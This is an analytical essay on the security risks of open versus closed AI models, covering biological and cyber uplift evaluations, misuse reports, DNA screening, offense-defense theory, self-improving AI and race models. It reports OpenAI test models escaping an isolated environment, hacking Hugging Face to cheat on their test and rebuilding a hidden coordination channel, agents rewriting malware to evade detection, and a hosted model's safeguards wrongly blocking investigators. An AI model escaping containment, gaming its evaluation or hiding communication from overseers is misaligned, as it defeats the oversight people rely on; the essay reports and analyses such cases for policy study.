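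Anthropic has also changed the wording of CB-2. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the threshold used to cover AI that could "significantly help" threat actors. Anthropic calls the change a clarification, according to *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* on ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms.

The difference between the old and new wording is larger than that word suggests. A model that makes an expert team much faster, without replacing its rarest expert, could count as CB-2 under the old wording but not under the new one. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 without safeguards in nearly these terms. A model judged "below CB-2" could therefore still give real help to a state programme.

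### Skilled people and state programmes

For the Mythos 5.1 assessment, Anthropic asked specialists to develop catastrophic scenarios with the model and rate its help from 0 to 4. The biologists' median score was 2, meaning the model saves an expert meaningful time and fills gaps in neighbouring fields. Two chemists rated it about as useful as a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it 0. Nobody gave it a 4, the score for a world-leading expert. MCNAIR, a group that reviewed the public evidence, pointed out how much the CB-2 judgement depends on such labour-intensive evaluations.

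In a defensive exercise, five teams had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from an engineered fungus. Each team paired a biologist with someone skilled in using AI. The two teams with a plant-disease specialist scored slightly higher on average, but the graders couldn't reliably tell their work from that of the three teams without a specialist. Seven of nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model. This is good evidence that AI helps trained biologists plan outside their speciality, though nobody tested the plans on plants.

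In the weapons scenarios, the model gave over-optimistic plans, got quantities wrong by a factor of ten or more, and produced figures that turned out to be guesses. Users who knew how to challenge it got corrections, while others carried the errors forward. Hong and colleagues suggest that the same problem explains their disappointing results with novices. So at present, AI probably helps skilled individuals more than beginners, even though beginners have more to learn.

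Some evidence also comes from real users. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes five cases of biological research that could support weapons development. The users were working scientists who had got round the company's geographic restrictions, and Anthropic doesn't claim that they intended harm. It withheld their names, countries and many technical details, so outsiders can't check its interpretation.

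In the first case, Anthropic's filter blocked a funding application for research at a military institute to make the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity. The request came through a platform that served dozens of life scientists. Its developers later used more permissive models from other companies for requests that Claude would refuse. Anthropic banned the accounts it had found, but the operator was back within days.

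In another case, a researcher planning work on bird flu exchanged thousands of messages with Claude. The filters confined these to Anthropic's weakest models, which the company judged had given mainly clerical help. However, Opus 5 drafted a complete grant application on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox, in about an hour. The filters allowed this because the proposal was about weakening a virus. In the last two cases, researchers worked on venoms and toxins with little interference, because the filters mainly guard against giving novices access to known weapons.

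Anthropic also examined 30 days of activity linked to institutions in adversarial states and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. The disclosures show that state-supported researchers evade the restrictions to use American models and that the models save them time, but they don't show that anyone has come closer to having a weapon.

CBS News points out that Anthropic could discover these uses partly because Claude runs on a closed system that the company oversees.

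### Materials, facilities and DNA orders

AI doesn't supply pathogens, laboratories or months of careful practical work. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had plenty of money and members with scientific training, but its attempts to use biological weapons in the 1990s failed, partly because its strains were harmless or unsuitable. A good AI adviser might have caught such a mistake, but it couldn't have done the laboratory work, which a group has to do while hiding from the police.

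The physical barrier is higher still for nuclear weapons. CSIS notes that AI can't provide enriched uranium, specialised facilities or precision manufacturing. A state that already has a nuclear industry could gain more, for instance from help with design and procurement.

In biology, a good place for a check is the physical step of obtaining DNA, which many laboratories order from companies that make it to specification. In DNA synthesis screening, these companies compare each order with the sequences of dangerous organisms, and they may also check who the customer is. Screening works equally well whether the design came from a hosted model, an open-weight model or a textbook, so it is one of the few defences that publishing a model's weights does not weaken.

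CSIS reports that an update to the US government's screening framework was due in August 2025 and was still unfinished a year later. CSIS also wants the framework to cover both public and private laboratories. Gaps in coverage matter because a buyer can avoid screening by finding one supplier that doesn't check.

AI could also help people to get round screening. Anthropic used a test from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio to measure whether a model can design DNA that would pass a company's checks and still assemble into a dangerous virus. Mythos 5.1 met all five criteria for one of ten pathogens. Anthropic doubts that the scores predict whether a design would work in a laboratory, and it plans to retire the test. For now, unscreened orders look like a bigger weakness than designs that evade screening. Screening is most effective against novices and individuals, and does very little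 to stop a state that can make its own DNA.

### AI as an attacker on computer networks

In computer security, evaluators can let the model carry out a simulated attack and see how far it gets. Britain's AISI gave Claude Mythos Preview ten attempts at The Last Ones, its 32-step simulated attack. The model completed the whole attack in three of them, and a later version did so in six. With so few attempts, the difference could easily be luck. Even at three in ten, an attacker who tried three similar networks would have about a two-in-three chance of completing the attack on at least one.

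Real networks would often be harder to attack, because a failed attempt may alert a company's security staff. AISI's test also measures what a model can do by itself, not how much it helps a particular attacker.

Anthropic's threat report covering December 2025 to August 2026 gives some idea of what attackers gain from AI. None of the attackers in its hacking cases used the company's strongest models. Several cases involve suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective that steals data and demands money to keep it private. One operator automatically downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched them for passwords and keys that developers had left in the code. In another attack, AI agents did nearly all the work of collecting login credentials for more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours.

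Anthropic describes a Russian state espionage operation consistent with the work of the group known as Midnight Blizzard. The hackers' AI agents checked whether security products detected their malware, then rewrote it until it went undetected. Each new detection used to slow attackers down. If they can automate the repairs, each detection takes more work from defenders than from attackers. These hackers were capable before they had AI, but it let them work faster and at a larger scale.

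The evidence on novices is weaker. Anthropic says individuals now run campaigns that would have needed many skilled operators a year earlier. That is plausible, because a model can do the hacking itself without having to teach anyone a manual skill. But the company chose its most notable cases and had no control group. A beginner must also avoid being caught, and some criminals in its cases were careless about that even with AI.

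AI has also helped defenders. Systems in the AI Cyber Challenge, a competition run by the American defence research agency DARPA, found 18 previously unknown vulnerabilities in real software and produced 11 patches, according to CSIS.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI models carried out a serious attack without a human attacker. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of some of its models in an environment that should have been isolated. The models found a way onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models and other AI resources. They exploited a previously unknown vulnerability, moved from system to system and took information that helped them cheat on the test.

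According to a timeline cited by CSIS, there had been warning signs for weeks. Models in training had used shared infrastructure to coordinate exploits. OpenAI fixed the immediate weakness and resumed training, but within days the agents had rebuilt their communication channel.

Hugging Face's own investigators also used AI to reconstruct more than 17,000 logged events in hours instead of days. They first tried a hosted model, but its safeguards blocked them. The Indian Express reports that this model was probably Claude Fable 5, and that the company then switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model. CBS News says the safeguards misclassified reverse engineering as an attempted exploit.

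Both sides of the openness debate can cite this incident. The attacking models were closed, so keeping weights private hadn't protected Hugging Face. GLM-5.2 was months behind the frontier in cyber skills but good enough to analyse the logs, which suggests that some defensive work needs less capability than the attack did. But the refusal was a fault in one provider's safeguards. A hosted model that allowed verified investigators to do such work could have helped just as much, without giving criminals the same access.

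### Does more capability favour attackers or defenders?

Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe argue in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019) that when attackers and defenders both become more capable, the change often helps attackers at first and defenders later. For example, if two countries each have a few soldiers along a long border, an invader can find a gap, but if both have many more, the defender can guard the whole border. They think software vulnerabilities may follow a similar pattern.

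A small example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose that a program has 100 flaws and that each side, using equally good tools, independently finds any given flaw with probability *p*. If the defender fixes every flaw it finds, the average number that only the attacker knows about is:

100 × *p* × (1 − *p*)

Better tools first hurt the defender and then help, because the number of flaws the attacker can use rises from about one when *p* is 1 per cent to 25 at 50 per cent, then falls back to about one at 99 per cent.

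However, this assumes that the defender fixes everything at once. If the defender fixes only a share *q* of the flaws it finds in time, the attacker can use 100 × *p* × (1 − *q* × *p*) flaws. With *q* at 80 per cent, that number starts to fall once *p* passes about 63 per cent, but 21 flaws remain when *p* is 99 per cent. With *q* at half or less, the number keeps rising with *p*, so better tools always help the attacker. A cloud company that updates its own servers may therefore reach the stage where AI favours defence, while a hospital full of old equipment may never reach it.

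The example also assumes the two searches are independent. If both sides use the same model, they will tend to find the same flaws, so it matters a great deal who runs it first.

*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe, 2020) examines how publishing research can help both attackers and defenders. Attackers gain more if they would not have acquired the knowledge anyway and are able to apply it. Defenders gain more if publication gets more people working on a solution, and if a good solution exists and is easy to spread. The paper warns that the norms of computer security may not suit AI research, because a software company can often send a patch to all its users, while many other weaknesses have no such fix.

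The same questions apply to releasing a model. The answers are fairly encouraging for well-maintained software but much worse for a pandemic virus, because a vaccine takes time to develop, test, manufacture and give to billions of people. For now, the public's main protection is that few attackers can apply the knowledge, as the low completion rates in Hong and colleagues' study suggest. That protection will weaken if models become better at teaching or laboratories become more automated.

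Defenders in biology don't always need to know which pathogen is coming. In *Which Future?*, Nielsen (2026) compares the problem to fire. Societies limit fire damage with fire-resistant materials, alarms and building codes, rather than by trying to prevent the misuse of matches. As of 2014, the United States spent more than $300 billion a year on fire safety. Cleaner indoor air and early detection of outbreaks would similarly limit harm from both natural and engineered diseases. But Nielsen points out that institutions are often slow to put such defences in place, while AI may speed up the discovery of threats.

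### The open letter and Amodei's reply

On 24 July 2026, more than 70 companies argued in a public letter, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), that openness helps defenders. The signatories included Hugging Face, which had just been attacked. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), the arrival of Kimi K3 prompted the letter, which aimed to persuade Washington not to restrict open weights.

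The letter's main security argument is that attackers will use advanced AI, so defenders need models of comparable ability to detect and simulate attacks. Open weights let many teams look for vulnerabilities and fix them. Relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure, which can be breached or fail in ways outsiders can't see. The signatories accept that nobody can recall published weights and that modified copies are hard to trace.

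Dario Amodei replied on 27 July in a post for Anthropic. He agreed that open weights widen access and increase competition, and said that his company had never called for a ban on them. But he thought broad access was at least as likely to favour attackers as defenders. For example, he said a sufficiently capable model might let people quickly turn a pandemic-level virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while defence would take years even in the best case. He wants mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed.

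Both sides have commercial interests, since Nvidia sells chips to anyone who runs models and Anthropic sells access to closed ones. They also partly fail to address each other's arguments. The letter's security argument is about computer attacks and hardly covers biology. Amodei's "necessarily" overstates the letter's claim, which is only that openness "may be" one of the most important paths to safety.

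The letter's case for open weights is reasonable in computer security. Defenders include small companies and volunteers who maintain free software all over the world, and it would be hard to identify them all and give them special access. Hugging Face's experience shows that access to a model nobody can switch off has practical value. But defenders gain from open weights only if they fix vulnerabilities faster than attackers exploit them, and the letter gives no evidence that most organisations can.

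In biology, Amodei is probably right about the direction. Operation Warp Speed, the American programme he cites, helped produce Covid-19 vaccines within a year, which is very fast for a vaccine but slow compared with the spread of a virus. Many people who design vaccines and monitor outbreaks work for institutions that an AI provider can identify, so they would lose less than software defenders would if the most dangerous biological abilities were available only on hosted models.

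Amodei's premise about attackers is much less certain. Weaponising a virus "quickly", with common materials, goes far beyond anything in the laboratory trial, and Anthropic's own experts found serious errors in Mythos 5.1's plans. Amodei presents the premise as a worry about future models and says testing should settle it. The evidence doesn't yet show that today's open-weight models enable a novice to make such a weapon. It does support a separate rule for biology, because a mistake there could kill far more people than most computer attacks and would be much harder to repair.

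### New kinds of weapon

AI has already helped to design complete, working new viruses. CSIS describes a study, published in August 2026, in which models trained on genetic sequences generated thousands of candidate genomes for bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria. The researchers made and tested nearly 300 of them, and only 16 worked. The work required experts, specially adapted models and a great deal of laboratory screening.

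Designing a new virus that spreads among people and causes a chosen disease is still conjecture. Bacteriophages are easier to design because they infect bacteria, which are far simpler than human beings with immune systems, and because researchers can test them safely in large numbers. Nielsen, who isn't a biologist, has found experts sharply divided about how soon AI will be able to design viruses to order. He expects strong commercial pressure to develop this ability, since gene therapy needs viruses that can enter human cells and evade immunity.

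Today's general models also seem weak at inventing weapons. When Anthropic's science fellows tried to design a new or enhanced agent with Mythos 5.1, reviewers rated the plans only marginally feasible. Experts and less specialised participants reported that the model rarely produced new ideas and kept proposing the same design. The fellows had to draw on their own expertise to get useful answers.

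Some feared weapons don't exist even as prototypes. In 2024 Katarzyna Adamala and colleagues recommended in *Science* that nobody try to make mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms whose molecules would be mirror images of those in natural life. Many immune defences might fail to recognise them. AI might shorten the research needed to make them, but nobody has shown that it can.

The evidence is more concrete for conventional weapons. Anthropic found a small team in Russia, probably freelancers, using Claude to write software for a swarm of attack drones. The design let the drones select targets, including people, and detonate without a human decision. The team ran the software in simulation and loaded code onto real circuit boards, but Anthropic does not report that the swarm flew. A group in Yemen test-fired a guided rocket after using Claude to develop its guidance software. The test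 apparently failed, and within hours the group asked Claude why. Both groups already had hardware and engineering skills, so these cases are evidence of what skilled teams gain from AI.

Nielsen worries more about weapons nobody has thought of. In 1954 American physicists expected the thermonuclear test Castle Bravo to release the energy of 6 million tonnes of TNT. It released 15 million because one form of lithium in the bomb, which they had assumed would stay inert, reacted. Nielsen thinks an AI far more capable than humans would probably find cheap and simple ways to cause ruin, though he accepts that well-informed people have very different intuitions. Castle Bravo supports his claim that experts can miss a danger, but it is not evidence that the undiscovered dangers are cheap, since building the bomb took a national weapons programme.

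## AI that improves AI in many hands

If everybody could use a model that can do AI research, the number of frontier developers might grow from a handful to thousands, and careful behaviour by the original handful would no longer protect anyone. That depends on what else AI research requires. A team needs ideas worth trying, code to test them, experiments to find out which ones work, computing power for the experiments and the final training run, and training data. Today's models are good at writing code but inconsistent at coming up with ideas, and a team still has to obtain the chips to run its experiments.

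### What the companies measure in their own laboratories

Anthropic has published the most detailed figures so far. Its R&D Automation Index, released in September 2026, grades the company's own AI research on a scale designed by Epoch AI, from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human in the loop). Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that AI at AL3 does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, it does most of a task from a general instruction while somebody supervises, and Anthropic says that Claude "leads" this work. Claude led 26 per cent of the work in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Over 90 per cent of the work was at AL3 or AL4, and none was at AL5.

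Anthropic compiled the index from Slack messages and other internal records, which outsiders can't check. Claude's share of the work also doesn't measure speed, because if Claude leads the easiest quarter, staff may still spend nearly all their time on the rest. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reports that human review of code has become the company's bottleneck. But the lack of AL5 work isn't very reassuring. METR, which tests what AI systems can do, argues in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that an earlier Anthropic report overlooked that research could speed up a great deal before AI does all of it.

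OpenAI announced on 6 September that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, the company's research staff were running 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. However, over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention, and very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning. People still choose the research priorities and decide which results to pursue.

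It is unclear how much all this speeds up research. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that Anthropic, in its August risk report, described its research as significantly faster with AI, but not yet twice as fast. Kwa (2026), who works at METR, estimates that coding agents alone have more than doubled a researcher's effective output. He bases this on the code that Anthropic's staff merged per day, which was eight times as much in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024, and he assumes that the new code is as good as the old and no wordier. Others at METR disagree with his estimate. Both claims could be true, because a researcher who gets twice as much done may still have to wait for the same chips.

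### Engineering and judgement

Much of this evidence comes from companies that sell the models. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran an outside test in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and gave each question to an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8. The agent had six days, $3,000 of model use, credits for renting chips, and internet access. The researchers who wrote each original paper then graded the agent's paper as they would a conference submission.

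The agents did all the engineering without help, but the authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6 overall. The agents began well, proposing directions close to those the authors had taken, but dismissed these ideas after testing them on small, hand-picked or synthetic datasets. They dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours. AI reviewers never recommended acceptance in dozens of rounds of revision, and the agents responded by adding caveats to their findings instead of redesigning the research. Both agents finished with more than half of the model budget unspent.

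Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew they were reading AI-written work. They may also have preferred their own way of answering the question. But a rerun of one paper with GPT-5.6 Sol produced nearly all the same failures, so they weren't limited to one model. Kirgis and colleagues plan further tests with newer models.

Agents do much better when a computer can score the result. They have beaten human experts at improving models roughly on the level of GPT-2, which dates from 2019. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes the CORE-Bench benchmark, in which a model must reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data. AI systems succeeded about 20 per cent of the time in 2024, and fifteen months later they had practically solved the benchmark.

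Because of this difference, present models may help followers more than leaders, at least where the leader has published enough to copy. A leader has to decide what is worth trying, and the agents in the NeurIPS test failed at that. A follower already knows that something works and has a score to aim for, so it needs less judgement and more engineering. But if the leader has kept its method secret, the follower still has to rediscover it by experiment.

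### Feedback that isn't yet self-sustaining

Better AI speeds up research, which produces better AI. The worry about putting this loop in many hands is greatest if it can keep accelerating by itself. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, call acceleration self-sustaining when progress speeds up without any growth in outside inputs such as staff and chips. In their model this happens if the following product is greater than 1:

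return to research × research gained per unit of capability × capability gained from better algorithms

They estimate the first factor from history. Each year, algorithms have become about three times as efficient and the number of researchers and chips has roughly tripled, so 1 per cent more research effort yields about 1 per cent more efficiency. For the third factor, they use Epoch's Capabilities Index, on which a 1 per cent gain in efficiency adds about 0.065 points. The loop then sustains itself if each extra point makes research about 15 per cent more productive, because at that rate a 1 per cent gain in efficiency leads to another 1 per cent gain.

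Nobody has properly measured the second factor. Cunningham and colleagues estimate it roughly from the 16-point gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet was released in February 2025, AI's benefit to engineers was still unclear, but Anthropic's staff have since reported getting four times as much done with Claude. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent a point, so a 1 per cent gain in efficiency leads to a further gain of only about 0.6 per cent. Each round is smaller than the last, so progress slows unless somebody adds people or chips.

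Cunningham and colleagues think that the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and METR also doubts surveys of this kind in its review. If the true gain was twofold, it averages about 4 per cent a point, but the benefit has probably been growing. If all of it came in the last eight points, a true fourfold gain would be more than 17 per cent a point, which is above the threshold, while a twofold gain would be 9 per cent, which is below it. "Not yet self-sustaining" is the best reading of the evidence, but it depends on doubting the staff's estimate, and Cunningham and colleagues don't rule out crossing the threshold soon.

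Crossing it might also bring only a short burst of progress. AI will probably improve some parts of training much more than others. If half of the computation goes to a step that AI can't improve, even eliminating the other half would only double efficiency.

Above the threshold, outsiders with a public research model and a fixed set of chips could in principle keep accelerating without buying anything more, whereas below it the boost they get from the model fades. But Cunningham and colleagues' figures come from leading companies, and there are good reasons to think the loop is weaker for a group with little computing power.

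### The computing bottleneck

Forethought's *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* argues that computing power may not hold back AI progress. Soon after AI can do all of the research, developers could run far more automated researchers than there are leading human ones. These automated researchers would improve software, so they wouldn't have to wait for new chip factories.

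But automated researchers need chips to run on and more chips to test their ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 10 per cent of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went into final training runs and 90 per cent into experiments. In Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*, Forethought's Tom Davidson accepts that limited compute is the strongest objection to a software explosion, but he thinks AI might get round it by finding ways to experiment with much less compute. Nobody has good evidence either way on how far extra automated researchers can replace compute-heavy experiments, since the one attempt to estimate this that Cunningham and colleagues cite was inconclusive.

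Using a public model wouldn't cost outsiders much by comparison. OpenAI's median researcher now uses more than $600 of AI a day at public prices, or about $150,000 over 250 working days. A start-up or a university department could pay that for a few people, but not for thousands of experiments on frontier-sized models, and what it learned from small models might not carry over to larger ones. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that algorithms for the basic stage of training have improved by a factor of only 1.5 a year at small scale, compared with 2.5 at frontier scale. In an extreme case, a better algorithm would be worthless to anyone without the chips to exploit it.

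Estimates of progress in algorithms range from these figures to about three times a year for basic training and as much as ten times for the whole process. The table shows how long a developer with fixed computing power would need to match today's leader at each rate, assuming it gets every improvement immediately and nothing else helps it.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | With a tenth of the leader's compute | With a thousandth |
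|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 5.7 years | 17 years |
| 2.5 times | 2.5 years | 7.5 years |
| 3 times | 2.1 years | 6.3 years |
| 10 times | 1 year | 3 years |

The best open-weight developers have done better than every row of this table. In 2025 MiniMax and Zhipu together spent less than a tenth as much on compute as Anthropic, yet the general lag in 2026 was around four to eight months. The comparison is loose, because total spending isn't the same as the compute in one training run, but it suggests that catching up takes less compute than the usual efficiency estimates imply. This is presumably because followers skip the leader's failed experiments and learn from its models' answers. Large differences in compute matter more for a small group than for a rival company, because skipping failed experiments won't make up for having a thousandth of the chips.

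Z.ai got all of GLM-5.3's gains by further training an existing base model. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, a blog post from around August 2026, therefore goes too far in concluding that people with an open-weight model can use it but not improve it. Improving a single skill is also cheap. A commenter in one online discussion pointed to a small model that was poor at almost everything, but which $4,500 of extra training had made competitive with frontier models at school mathematics. Somebody who wants one dangerous skill may not need to become a frontier developer.

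Data is a smaller obstacle, though it also favours the large companies. The Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argues that AI will progress only as fast as it can gather information about the real world. Davidson replies that for AI research, the most useful data are examples of people doing AI research, which the companies produce every day. That answers the objection for Anthropic or OpenAI, but outsiders don't have this data. They can use a public model to generate practice problems and sample answers, but not the results of thousands of expensive experiments.

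Public access to a research-capable model would probably help some well-funded companies, and perhaps some universities and governments, follow the leading AI developers more closely. It is unlikely to turn thousands of small groups into frontier developers as long as large experiments remain necessary. That could change if the efficiency gains are near the top of the range, or if AI learns to get the same information from much smaller experiments.

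### Leaders and followers at different speeds

If AI speeds up research, it also changes how long followers take to catch up. In a simple model with invented numbers, the lag can shrink or grow, depending on who speeds up. Suppose followers start four months behind the leader and both have been moving at the same pace, 1x.

If everyone gets a research model that doubles their pace, followers who were four months behind cover the same progress in two. The lag falls to two months and stays there. Society then has half as long to prepare for each new capability before it becomes public, even though no follower has overtaken a leader.

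If instead the leader moves at 2x and followers at only 1.3x, followers reach today's frontier capability in 4 ÷ 1.3, or about three months, which is still sooner than before. Over the next year, however, the leader makes 24 months' worth of progress at the old pace. Followers have to cover those 24 months plus the four they started behind, which takes them 28 ÷ 1.3, or about 21.5 months. They therefore reach the capability the leader will have a year from now about 9.5 months later than the leader.

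| Leader's pace | Followers' pace | Months until followers reach today's frontier | Lag for what the leader reaches in a year (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1x | 1x | 4 | 4 |
| 2x | 2x | 2 | 2 |
| 2x | 1.75x | 2.3 | 4 |
| 2x | 1.3x | 3.1 | 9.5 |

The third row shows that followers may not match the leader's pace even if a research model is made public. They have fewer chips to test their ideas, so they might gain less from the same model. With a speedup below 1.75x, they would be further behind in a year than they are now.

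Withholding research models from the public tends to produce the last row. The leader's staff use the strongest model, while followers use older ones. Followers in the example still move at 1.3x rather than 1x, because the older models write decent code and the leader's products and publications reveal some of its ideas. The leader can still sell the public a good general model, as long as it withholds the one that does its research. In 2025 Davidson suggested to the magazine Transformer that companies might come to do this. At the time, most researchers the magazine spoke to believed that the best internal models were only one release ahead of the public ones, partly because companies needed to impress investors.

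But the 9.5-month lag depends on followers staying at 1.3x all year. Suppose today's research model is what doubled the leader's pace, and followers build an equivalent about three months later that doubles theirs too. The lag then stays at about three months. Withholding opens up a long lead only if the leader's newer models keep adding to its speed or followers lack the chips to make full use of their own models. On present evidence, a lack of chips looks like the more dependable barrier, so withholding the model is not a substitute for an advantage in compute.

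Followers can also get a capability sooner even as their lag behind the leader grows. With no speed-up, the capability in the example would have reached them in 28 months. It arrives in 14 if everyone doubles their pace, and in 21.5 if only the leader does. Withholding still gives defenders more warning than open access would. But by the end of the year, the leader is ahead by about 12 months of progress at the old pace, up from four at the start. Cunningham and colleagues warn that companies with only slightly different technical skill could end up with very different amounts of power. If the leader keeps its best models private, outsiders may not know how far ahead it is.

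### When nobody can switch it off

Loss of control means an AI system does things the people responsible for it don't want, and they can't stop or correct it. The provider of a hosted model at least has the means to intervene. OpenAI temporarily shut down the service it used for training on 20 July, after finding that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. Anthropic automatically checks every action of its internal research agents. In August, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, this check blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions, which works out to more than 21,000.

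People who run an open-weight model can skip such a check, and many will. Nobody can turn off every copy, because each person controls only their own. A model that can rent servers, copy itself onto them, alter its own weights or train a successor might eventually have copies that no person operates. Research ability makes those copies harder to stop, because a model that can modify itself may lose the weaknesses that defenders had planned to exploit.

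*AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks*, an essay from February 2026, argues that the world has "essentially no plan in place" for AI that can improve AI being in many hands. Nearly all the leading companies' defences depend on keeping the weights private. Anthropic's controls on Claude, however good, do nothing about a comparable open model released a year later. Even without malicious users, some of the many operators will be careless, and some will give up control on purpose to see what happens. In 2023 an anonymous developer told an early AI agent called ChaosGPT to destroy humanity, but it wasn't capable enough to do serious damage.

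Daniel Kokotajlo, co-creator of *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI rapidly takes over AI research, gave the main reply in a discussion under the 2025 post *It Is Untenable That Near-Future AI Scenario Models*. He argued that a year's lag during such a period "means irrelevance". By the time an open model could do what had been frightening a year earlier, governments and companies would have far more capable systems to find and stop it, though he wasn't confident of this. Astral Codex Ten argues more modestly that if closed models are well aligned (meaning they reliably pursue what people want), they will have about six months to warn of a dangerous open model, prepare for it and work out a strategy.

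The February essay objects that stopping every dangerous use would require surveillance of open-model users worldwide, which no country could impose alone, however good its AI. It also predicts that dangerous open models will arrive before the superhuman defenders do. The disagreement is largely about how fast AI will improve. Very fast progress would make last year's model a weak opponent for newer systems, but if progress is slower, a model that was dangerous in a laboratory in 2027 could still be dangerous on thousands of private machines in 2028, and the newer systems might not be good enough to contain it.

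The reply is fairly convincing about an outright takeover. A rogue copy of an old model would face newer models running on far more computing power. It would also need its own chips. Kimi K3's weights take up 1.4 terabytes even when compressed, so copies of a model that size would have to run on servers, where a hosting company might notice them. Smaller models would be harder to find. The reply is less convincing about serious damage short of a takeover, because defenders who are certain to win eventually may still lose a hospital network or a power grid first.

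It also depends on frontier systems being aligned. Astral Codex Ten itself says that nobody currently knows how to align AI, so open-weight users wouldn't be spoiling a safe situation at the large companies. OpenAI concedes that it doesn't yet know how to reach fully self-improving AI safely. In a sample week in July, Anthropic devoted about 6 per cent of its research compute to safety, or 12 per cent of the part that AI directed. If frontier systems are untrustworthy, a six-month lead over open models could mean only that the trouble starts inside a company.

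The leader can also easily lose its lead while trying to make those systems trustworthy. If the leader in the earlier example returns to its old pace to work on safety while followers continue at 1.3x with public models, the followers catch up in a little over 13 months. The 2025 post makes a similar point, that slowing down may reduce the danger from the leading laboratories but leave the world waiting longer for defences against everybody else's models.

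## How access and restriction change races

A leader that slows down to make its AI safe gives up part of its lead, which may already be small if a rival is close behind. Publishing an AI model tends to narrow the gap between rivals, and withholding it can preserve that gap. Either choice also affects how much a rival expects to lose by coming second. Simple mathematical models of races suggest that either openness or restriction can make competitors reckless, depending mainly on how hostile they are and whether a small lead decides the outcome.

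### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level. The team with the highest score builds its AI first. The probability that this AI works as intended equals the winner's safety level, and otherwise it causes a disaster, so a winner with a safety level of 0.7 has a 30 per cent chance of causing one.

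Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everybody. If a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 minus its enmity towards that rival. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

The maximum skill level, μ, determines how much skill matters compared with taking risks. Giving up all precautions adds 1 to a team's score, which at μ = 1 is enough for even the weakest team to match the strongest. At μ = 10, it would rarely be enough to close the gap.

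In a race between two teams with μ and enmity both at 1, suppose neither team knows its own capability or its rival's. Both begin with a safety level of 0.8, and one cuts it to 0.79. Its chance of winning rises by about 1 percentage point. Winning is worth 0.8 and losing is worth nothing, so it gains about 0.008. The cut also adds 1 percentage point to the risk of disaster if the team wins, which happens about half the time, so it loses about 0.005. The cut therefore leaves the team better off. The rival has the same incentive, and both keep cutting until they reach 0.5, where the gain equals the loss. Half of these races end in disaster. If both teams had kept to total safety, each would still have won half the time, with no disasters.

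When nobody knows anyone's capability, the teams settle on a safety level of μ ÷ (enmity × number of teams), up to a maximum of 1. Extra teams lower safety because each team is less likely to win, and so has less to lose by making its own AI more dangerous. The table gives the risk of disaster at μ = 1, calculated from Armstrong and colleagues' formulas.

| Race | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
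|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Knowing more about capabilities makes the race more dangerous. A team that knows it is weak knows it can win only by taking risks. If everyone knows everyone's capability, how cautious the leader can be depends on its lead over the second team. With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, the leader can keep a safety level of only 0.3, because at any higher level the second team could overtake it by dropping all precautions.

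With the same lead and an enmity of 0.5, the leader can keep its safety at 0.6. To win, the second team would have to cut its own safety to 0.3, which would give it a 30 per cent chance of a success worth 1. If it lets the leader win, it has a 60 per cent chance of an outcome worth 0.5. Both choices have an expected value of 0.3, so the second team has no reason to cut its safety.

Adding teams to a race can reduce the danger. If skill matters much more than risk-taking (μ = 10), enmity is 1 and each team knows only its own capability, the risk falls from 1.3 per cent with two teams to 0.5 per cent with five. Only weak teams take risks then, and a weak team is unlikely to beat four others. But if all the teams know each other's capabilities, going from two teams to five raises the risk from about 10 per cent to 22 per cent.

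### Luck, and losers who can still do damage

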